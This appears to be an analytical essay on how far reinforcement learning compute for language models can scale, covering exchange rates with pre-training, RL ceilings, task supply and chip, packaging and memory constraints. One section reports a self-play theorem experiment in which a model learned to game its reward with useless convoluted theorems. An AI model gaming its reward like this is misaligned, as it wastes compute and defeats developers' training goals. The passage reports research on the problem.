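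Counting tokens probably overstates the difference in inference compute, since a model with more training often has more parameters and uses more FLOP per token. The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using software tools in conversations with customers. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, so inference cannot replace training indefinitely.

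### From 1,000 to 1,000,000

Ord doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six, which squares the factor of 1,000 to give 1,000,000. Squaring also magnifies any error in the conversion from inference to training.

| Source of the conversion | Inference increase worth 100 times more training | RL increase for a GPT-sized gain at the o1 slope | RL increase if RL matches inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
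| Epoch AI, low end | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 210 | 43,000 | 210 |
| Jones | 225 | 51,000 | 225 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 630 | 400,000 | 630 |
| Ord; Epoch AI, high end | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Ord's estimate falls from 1,000,000x to about 50,000x when Jones's actual result is used instead of the rounded one. Doubling the RL slope lowers it to between 100x and 1,000x.

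The million-fold figure is best read as a value near the middle of a very wide range, since Ord himself has used others. In the earlier essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, he wrote that ten times more inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 100 to 10,000 times more inference, or 10,000 to 100 million times more RL. In the forum discussion, he put the increase in total training compute at 100,000-fold.

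Ord's conclusion about feasibility holds under most of these corrections. To illustrate a millionfold increase, he says a developer would have to replace every chip in xAI's Colossus cluster with five data centres the size of Colossus. A 50,000-fold increase would mean replacing each chip with a quarter of such a data centre, which is still far out of reach. Only a steeper RL curve would bring the increase needed for a GPT-sized gain close to a thousandfold.

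The revised text is also a little less pessimistic. In October 2025 Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL. A month later he allowed for "10x or 100x". He also softened his statement that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence, writing instead that they may be losing it.

### Why RL might have a shallower slope

Ord supports his estimate with a theoretical argument. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token, while in RL it may get a single right-or-wrong score after thousands of tokens. He calculates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does.

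A forum commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob pointed out that this cannot explain the slope. Suppose that RL always needs 10,000 times more compute than pre-training to learn the same amount. If pre-training gives a score of B · log₁₀(C), RL gives

B · log₁₀(C / 10,000) = B · log₁₀(C) − 4B.

The RL curve is lower by a constant 4B points, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds B points. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

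Jacob suggested several ways this could happen. As a model gets closer to answering everything correctly, each score carries less information, although this may affect pre-training too. A model can also overfit, improving at its training tasks but not at others. And as rollouts get longer, the model receives fewer scores for the same compute.

Ord accepted the correction and worked out the effect of longer rollouts. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then gives half the improvement it would with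 rollouts of constant length.

This would account for a factor of two in the exponent, while Ord's estimate requires three (six orders of magnitude of RL for two of pre-training). Jacob guessed that the true factor was 1.5 to 2, so a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. He also expected the slope to improve. When RL was cheap, developers could increase compute more easily than they could make good tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks, which would reduce overfitting. Developers could also limit the length of rollouts, though harder problems may need long ones.

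A theoretical model shows another way the slope could change. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, November 2026) studies a simple learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, the learner earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts if it gets each decision right half the time, and in 53% if it gets each right 90% of the time. Learning is therefore slow at first and then speeds up, so a slope measured over two orders of magnitude may describe only one phase of training.

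### Comparing RL with pre-training directly

The calculation doesn't need inference if RL can be compared directly with pre-training. In September 2025, a month before Ord's essay, Epoch AI wrote that, with the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. If multiplying RL and pre-training compute by the same factor brings the same gain, a GPT-sized gain would take only 100 times more RL compute, a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure.

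Epoch AI also roughly estimated, from limited data, that reasoning techniques could reduce pre-training about tenfold without loss of performance. The gain varies widely by task. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures it as the extra pre-training that would have had the same effect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times higher on AIME-style problems than on GPQA Diamond, and some tasks gained almost nothing. These figures include the benefit of longer thinking, which Ord counts separately. They also date from when RL took a very small part of the training budget, so they are weak evidence about the next thousandfold increase.

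The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues allow a more controlled comparison. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on records of human games, then used RL to teach them to solve puzzles. They tried many ways of splitting compute between the two stages and estimated which split would score highest for each total budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

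An exchange rate follows from these shares. At the best division, one more FLOP must bring the same gain in either stage, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would raise the score. When scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the gain from one more FLOP is proportional to the slope divided by the compute already used. The ratio of the two slopes therefore equals the ratio of the two budgets:

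RL slope / pre-training slope = RL compute / pre-training compute.

A share of 20% gives 20/80 = 0.25, and a share of 28% gives 28/72 = 0.39. A tenfold increase in RL was thus worth between a quarter and two-fifths of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord's estimate, which he reached through a chain of doubtful conversions, implies one-third. The chess experiments give nearly the same result without using inference.

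This is the best support for Ord's rate, but it comes from small models playing chess, with estimated budgets of no more than 10²¹ FLOP. The rate also improved as the models grew, and it might continue to do so. However, Shen and colleagues counted only a model's first attempt at each puzzle. When they counted a success in any of 16 attempts, extra pre-training often helped more than RL did.

In the chess experiments, RL scores also rose faster in models with more pre-training, and a smaller experiment with a mathematics model showed the same pattern. The slope of RL therefore varies with pre-training, and a developer that increased RL compute a thousandfold without improving the pre-trained model would miss part of the gain. If it started with compute divided equally between pre-training and RL, RL would end up with 99.9% of the total, far above the best share in any of the chess experiments.

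The same reasoning favours RL when applied to commercial models. If xAI's equal division of compute for Grok 4 was the best one, then a tenfold increase in RL was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. But xAI may not have known the best division. Another forum commenter noted that a developer may also favour RL because it can teach skills that ordinary text does not contain, and because good text for pre-training may run out. The best share of compute for RL does not have to keep rising with the budget. In the model by Patel and colleagues, it can change direction as the budget grows, and it is higher when the worked examples used before RL contain more errors.

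### What a thousandfold increase would buy

The evidence is consistent with at least three estimates of what a thousandfold increase in RL compute would achieve. By Ord's estimate, it would match a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If the RL slope is twice as steep and the rest of his argument stays the same, it would match a hundredfold increase. If RL is on a par with pre-training, as Epoch AI suggested in 2025, it would match a thousandfold increase. Each GPT generation took a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, so the three estimates amount to half, one, and one and a half GPT-sized gains.

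| Exchange rate | Pre-training increase with the same effect as 1,000 times more RL | GPT-sized gains | RL increase for one GPT-sized gain | Size of that RL run (FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ord's rate | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10³² |
| Double the RL slope | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| RL on a par with pre-training | 1,000 | 1.5 | 100 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

If RL compute grows fourfold a year, a GPT-sized gain from RL alone would take about ten years at Ord's rate. It would take five years if the slope were twice as steep, and a little over three if RL scaled as well as pre-training.

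Another thousandfold increase in RL compute would most likely yield a gain of between half a GPT generation and one generation. Ord's argument gives 0.64 of a generation using Jones's measured rate instead of the rounded one, and Jacob's guess gives between 0.75 and 1. The chess experiments give 0.4 to 0.6, but the rate in them was improving with scale. Parity would require the returns of 2024 and 2025, when RL was new and used a very small share of compute, to continue through another thousandfold increase.

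A gain of half a generation could still be valuable. At Ord's rate, a thousandfold increase in RL improves a model about as much as using 30 times more inference. The developer pays for the RL once, but would pay for the extra inference every time someone used the model. Ord called the step from o1 to o3 a great deal because it avoided a threefold increase in running costs and may have added only about a tenth to the cost of training. The thousandfold increase would save ten times as much inference but multiply the cost of training by about 500.

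All three cases assume that scores keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, but in longer RL experiments the curves eventually flatten.

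## What experiments show about returns, ceilings and the supply of tasks

The fullest evidence on how RL curves flatten comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 systems comparing ways of running RL. Their results follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

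R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its attainable gain, A − R₀. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint. The law applies to one model trained on one fixed set of tasks.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 0.5. At C_mid it has made half the possible gain and scores 50%. At 1,000 times C_mid, (C_mid / C)^B is the square root of 1/1,000, or about 0.03, so the model has made 1/1.03 = 97% of the gain and scores 78%. Another thousandfold increase in compute on the same tasks would add less than two points.

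| RL compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of gain, B = 0.3 | Share of gain, B = 0.5 | Share of gain, B = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 33% | 24% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 76% | 99% |
| 100 | 80% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 97% | over 99.9% |

In the experiments, B was about 2, so nearly the whole climb took place within a hundredfold range of compute. In OpenAI's o1 chart, performance rose from 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, which implies a B of only about 0.3 if the curve runs from 0 to 100%.

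The difference may come from the tasks, since Khatri and colleagues trained and tested on problems from a single mathematics collection, while OpenAI probably used a much broader mix. If each kind of task has a steep curve but the midpoints are far apart, the average rises slowly over a wide range of compute. A developer could keep the average rising by adding tasks with later midpoints, but more compute on the old tasks would achieve little.

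### What raises the ceiling

Most of the comparisons used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. To test the law, they fitted it to the early part of a run and compared its predictions with the rest. In the longest case, they fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the results over the next 50,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, they used the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict results up to 45,000. These predictions extended to between two and three times the compute used for the fit.

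Some choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates weights assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the extra precision reduces the mismatch. Newer formulas for the update also raised the ceiling. Larger batches and longer responses (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the final score. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the small model and passed its score with a sixth of the RL compute.

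Other choices mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. These included how to average and normalise the scores, the order of the tasks, and whether some chips kept generating rollouts while others updated the weights.

The division is not entirely clean. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed and the recipe mainly lost efficiency. Fitted ceilings also differed by about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same recipe. A measured ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of model, method and tasks, and a better method can raise it.

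These experiments were all far below frontier scale. At 10 to 30% utilisation, 100,000 chip-hours on GB200s deliver roughly 0.9 to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest RL runs of late 2026, at an assumed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, use some 2,000 to 6,000 times as much compute, and the thousandfold run would use 2 to 6 million times as much.

### Base models and the shape of the curve

A second large set of experiments produced a law without a ceiling below 100%. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the error rate L, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and found that

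log L = −k · log C + E,

where k is the model's learning efficiency and E is a constant for each model. If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors, and a thousandfold increase would halve them.

Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion one, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, although the largest scored only about 50% on the test problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model.

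Pre-training affects both how fast a model improves during RL and how high it scores afterwards. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models that predicted human moves better before RL solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation between the two abilities rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. More RL therefore did not make up for weak pre-training. The study's mathematics model showed the same pattern.

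It is hard to tell in advance whether a given run's curve will flatten. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for a model with 20 million parameters, because their larger models had not begun to level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off and fell increasingly short of the straight line's predictions. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

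Their mathematical analysis suggests that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range, which would explain why a good fit is weak evidence for predictions far outside that range. Their runs allowed at most 16,384 tokens per rollout and used no more than about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each, a hundred-thousandth of the frontier figure. The experiments make it likely that a fixed set of tasks will stop yielding gains, but they don't show where a frontier model's ceiling is.

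### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once at k = 256.

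One study compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL version did. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the RL models could. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised its results at every k.

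Even on this reading, RL had plenty of room to improve. For each of the six algorithms tested, the RL model's score on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that closed this gap would be very valuable even if it gave the model no new abilities.

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if a second model judged its reasoning correct too. By that standard, an RL model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The paper also proved that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

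Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

A different objection is that RL could give a model what amounts to a new ability by making each step of a long task reliable. A participant in the online discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* quoted the example of a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. The participant replied that the gains from RL would still run out once every step was reliable.

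Experiments with agents support the objection. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) found that in tool use, the RL model's lead over its base model widened with more attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found a lasting lead, but it shrank or disappeared when the agent could take only a few turns.

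Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions taken from the same situation. In a coding task, the RL model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in 67.3% of cases and completed the task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. The RL model had mainly become better at recovering from errors, a skill that pass@k on short maths problems barely tests.

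Some experiments show RL succeeding where the base model always failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems that a pre-trained model never solved in many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly until the model was almost perfect. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

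RL does not always find a missing skill by itself. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had the individual skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve.

Many later results on small models fit the original finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school maths problems that a model answered correctly only after RL, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues saw pass@1024 fall on competition maths problems but rise from 34% to 51% on a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding test. They also proved that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often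 a model uses strategies it already has, so pass@k cannot settle the dispute.

The evidence suggests that RL on short problems mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while RL on long tasks can produce abilities that are new for practical purposes. Another thousandfold increase in RL compute is therefore more promising for agents than for mathematics questions with a single answer.

### Information per FLOP

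However, the model learns less per FLOP as rollouts get longer, because each rollout provides only a single score at its end. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates that learning from such scores instead of from every token reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

A simple calculation gives a figure in that range. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If each token of ordinary text carries about 3 bits, 10,000 tokens of pre-training supply 30,000 bits, while an RL rollout of the same length supplies at most one. RL also takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so it provides about 40,000 times less information per FLOP. With a rollout of a million tokens, it would provide about 4 million times less.

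*Bits per Sample*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that most scores carry much less than one bit. If p is the chance of success, a score carries on average

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

This equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0.01 when it succeeds once in a thousand. RL's disadvantage therefore also grows as tasks become harder for the model.

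Counting bits ignores how useful they are. Much of the information in a web page has nothing to do with solving problems, while a score measures what the developer wants to improve. That may be why RL achieved so much with so little compute in 2024 and 2025.

Developers could get more information from each rollout by scoring intermediate steps. Zhu and colleagues tried this in a simple grid game where they could calculate the exact value of every move, and the model performed much better when it had few turns. In a tool-use test without exact step scores, methods designed to reward individual steps did no better than ordinary RL under the same limits.

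### Why more compute needs more tasks

A model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score, so the easier tasks stop being useful as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that tasks that are still far too hard do not help either. A longer run therefore needs a steady supply of tasks just beyond what the model can reliably do.

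A model can practise the same tasks repeatedly, within limits. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training constant and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many tasks a large run needs. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters per token, each rollout takes a million tokens, and the model makes 16 attempts at a task each time it appears. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces about 300 million rollouts. If each task appears 25 times, the run needs about 800,000 different tasks, and a run with a thousand times the compute would need about 800 million. If the model were also ten times larger and its rollouts ten times longer, the larger run would need only 8 million tasks, but each would have to be long enough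 to take an agent ten million tokens.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved results on other maths tests, from grade-school problems to competitions, but hardly helped with programming or science questions, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same maths problems, many scores in other fields rose for one model and fell for the other. Developers therefore cannot count on training in mathematics and code to improve a model broadly.

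### How developers build tasks

A task for an agent needs an environment, which is a program that sets up a starting situation, carries out the agent's actions and returns the results. It also needs a way to check the outcome. For a coding agent, the environment might contain a software project, a terminal and tests. Mathematics problems need only a question and an answer, which is one reason they dominate the published experiments.

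Even simple tasks need quality control. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with 5,000 maths problems that software had translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They used another model to look for problems that translation errors had made impossible to prove, and kept only 3,323.

Developers seldom publish what they pay for tasks. At a hypothetical $1,000 per task, the estimate above implies a cost of $8 billion for 8 million tasks and $800 billion for 800 million. A developer could hardly have people write hundreds of millions of demanding tasks, so automated methods would have to produce most of them.

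One such method joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. A collection of 50,000 problems contains up to 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so the number of tasks would no longer be a constraint. But the pairs would cover the same subjects as the original problems.

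Problems that a model cannot solve can become usable for RL if the model is given a few worked solutions. Cai and colleagues looked for maths problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. A leading developer may have no stronger model to use and would then need solutions from human experts or another source.

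### What happens when a model can game the score

Models can also write tasks for themselves. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, one copy of a model invented theorems and another tried to prove them. The first copy earned a reward for theorems that were difficult for the second but that it could sometimes prove. In principle, the two copies could improve each other indefinitely.

In practice, the inventor learned to make theorems difficult in useless ways. It wrote long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or". These statements earned a high reward but did not help the solver prove the theorems the researchers cared about, so progress stalled while the process kept using compute.

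The researchers added a third copy of the model to judge whether each invented theorem was clear and relevant to an unsolved problem. This raised the fitted ceiling 7% above that of ordinary RL, well beyond the 1.1% uncertainty of the fit. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. But the judge worked only after the researchers had watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the invented theorems and rewritten its instructions to penalise them.

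Training in the theorem experiment produced more than 6 billion tokens, and the researchers say they found the problem because they trained for longer than earlier studies did. DeepSeek limited the same risk by keeping its model-graded phase short, but the thousandfold run would generate tens of millions of times as many tokens as the theorem experiment, even with a model of several hundred billion parameters.

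## Whether chip production can supply a thousandfold increase

The thousandfold run would need about 190 million H100-equivalents working for 100 days at 30% utilisation. Over that time, one H100-equivalent delivers

10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and the run takes 5 × 10²⁹. At 10% utilisation, which is closer to what chips achieve while generating rollouts, the number rises to about 580 million.

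Chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Running all of them for 100 days at 30% utilisation would have delivered about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the thousandfold run. At 10% utilisation, the total would have been about a thirtieth of that run. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the chips were in operation by then, depending on whether data centres take six months or three to install them.

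To sell more chips, designers need more of three components. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the model's weights and feed them to the dies, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move between them at full speed. Only a few companies make each component, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

### Leading-edge wafers

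A chip factory, or fab, prints dozens of logic dies on each wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. It names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5 nm family. Google's TPU v7 uses 3 nm, as does Rubin, the generation that Nvidia has just begun to ship.

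TSMC does not publish wafer counts, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate them from TSMC's revenue, using likely prices of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one. The quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million wafers worldwide in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 10% of them. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and Apple probably took more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

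On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC reported third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, with 3 nm accounting for 33% of its wafer sales. 张's *台积电法说会* reproduces the call in Chinese. If prices and wafers' share of revenue have not changed since late 2025, TSMC shipped about 650,000 3 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC has raised its prices, the true number is smaller.

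TSMC plans to start volume production at three more 3 nm fabs, in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In October it added a second new fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028, which implies about a year and a half from decision to production. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and says it has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC previously did not add capacity to a process once it had reached its planned level, but changed this policy for 3 nm because of demand for AI.

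Only a process that already works can be expanded this quickly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and raising output to full volume takes five to seven years. TSMC's next process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028. Compared with 2 nm, it will fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains would allow at most about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per wafer, roughly three years after 2 nm production began.

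TSMC may also find it harder to expand than it did a few months ago. In July it foresaw no bottlenecks, but in October it acknowledged that the supply of manufacturing equipment was tight. New competitors are unlikely to help much before the 2030s because a new process takes so long to develop. Elon Musk plans a chip plant called Terafab, but TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers took the October call as a sign of how much bargaining power TSMC's lead now gives it. The pace of expansion therefore depends heavily on how much demand TSMC expects.

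AI chip designers can also get more wafers without waiting for new fabs, by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. AI chips used only 10% of wafers in 2025, which left plenty of room for this, but that room is limited. Suppose the computing capacity of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each wafer yields 25% more computing power every year, which is generous given what A14 offers. AI chips then need twice as many wafers each year. If total wafer output grows by 30% a year, their share rises to 56% in 2029 and would pass 100% in 2031. If output keeps growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, AI chips use every wafer by 2033. After that, new AI capacity could grow only 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year.

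Other parts of the AI industry will want some of the same wafers. TSMC reports that agents are increasing demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) in AI data centres. Agents' training environments usually run on CPUs, so RL on long tasks adds to this demand. A count of H100-equivalents doesn't include these CPUs.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC also does most of the packaging for leading AI chips, using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). This method places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

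The shortage eased because TSMC expanded packaging faster than wafer production. Its packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000–110,000, while Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce estimate of 120,000–140,000. Cortex Advisory expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026.

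Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* also gives 140,000 wafers, but as TSMC's target for December 2026. Average output over the year would be nearer 105,000 a month, or about 1.3 million wafers in total. Nvidia has secured 650,000 of them. Even the higher estimates imply that packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2026, after growing about 2.6-fold in 2024, so its percentage growth is slowing.

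Packaging affects chip performance as well as the number of chips. A fab can print a die only up to a maximum size, so designers make a more powerful chip by joining several dies in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area of the largest single die and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. Chips can therefore keep getting faster even if the manufacturing process improves slowly, but each one uses more wafer and packaging capacity. Treating faster chips and more chips as separate sources of growth would count some factory output twice.

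### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's HBM. HBM replaced packaging as the tightest constraint during 2025. World HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, when the four AI designers bought about 90% of the supply. Their share was 97% in the last quarter of 2025, when sales were $11.2 billion.

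This left the designers far less room to outbid other customers for memory than for logic wafers. Part of their gain in 2025 came from a one-off change, when new US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled memory before the rules took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. If the shortage does last that long, the cause is probably the time needed to build and equip plants more than a lack of money.

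Newer chips have more memory relative to their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288. Since a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that is 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, an increase of more than 40%. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of total component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

Generating rollouts depends on memory speed, so a cluster with less memory per unit of arithmetic would have lower utilisation, and the run would need more chips.

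TSMC's management said on its January 2026 earnings call that the company's own wafer supply was the main constraint on AI, according to Statementdog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Epoch AI's figures are better evidence for 2025, and they suggest that memory was the tighter constraint, since AI designers bought nearly all the memory and only a small part of the logic. But TSMC's decision to build more 3 nm fabs, against its usual practice, suggests that wafers did become scarce in 2026. Memory and wafers could be short at once as Nvidia moves from 5 nm to 3 nm.

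### What the run would take from each supplier

The components used in 2025 give a rough measure of how far each supplier is from supporting the thousandfold run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled that year to 20 million H100-equivalents, so designers sold about 13 million. A run that needed 190 million would take 14.5 times as many as were sold in 2025, and 14.5 times as much of each component if the chips were of the same kind.

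| Component | Makers | Share of 2025 output used by the four designers | Needed for 190 million H100-equivalents, in years of 2025 world output | Needed for 580 million |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading-edge logic | Mainly TSMC | 10% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 87% | 13 | 38 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 90% | 13 | 39 |

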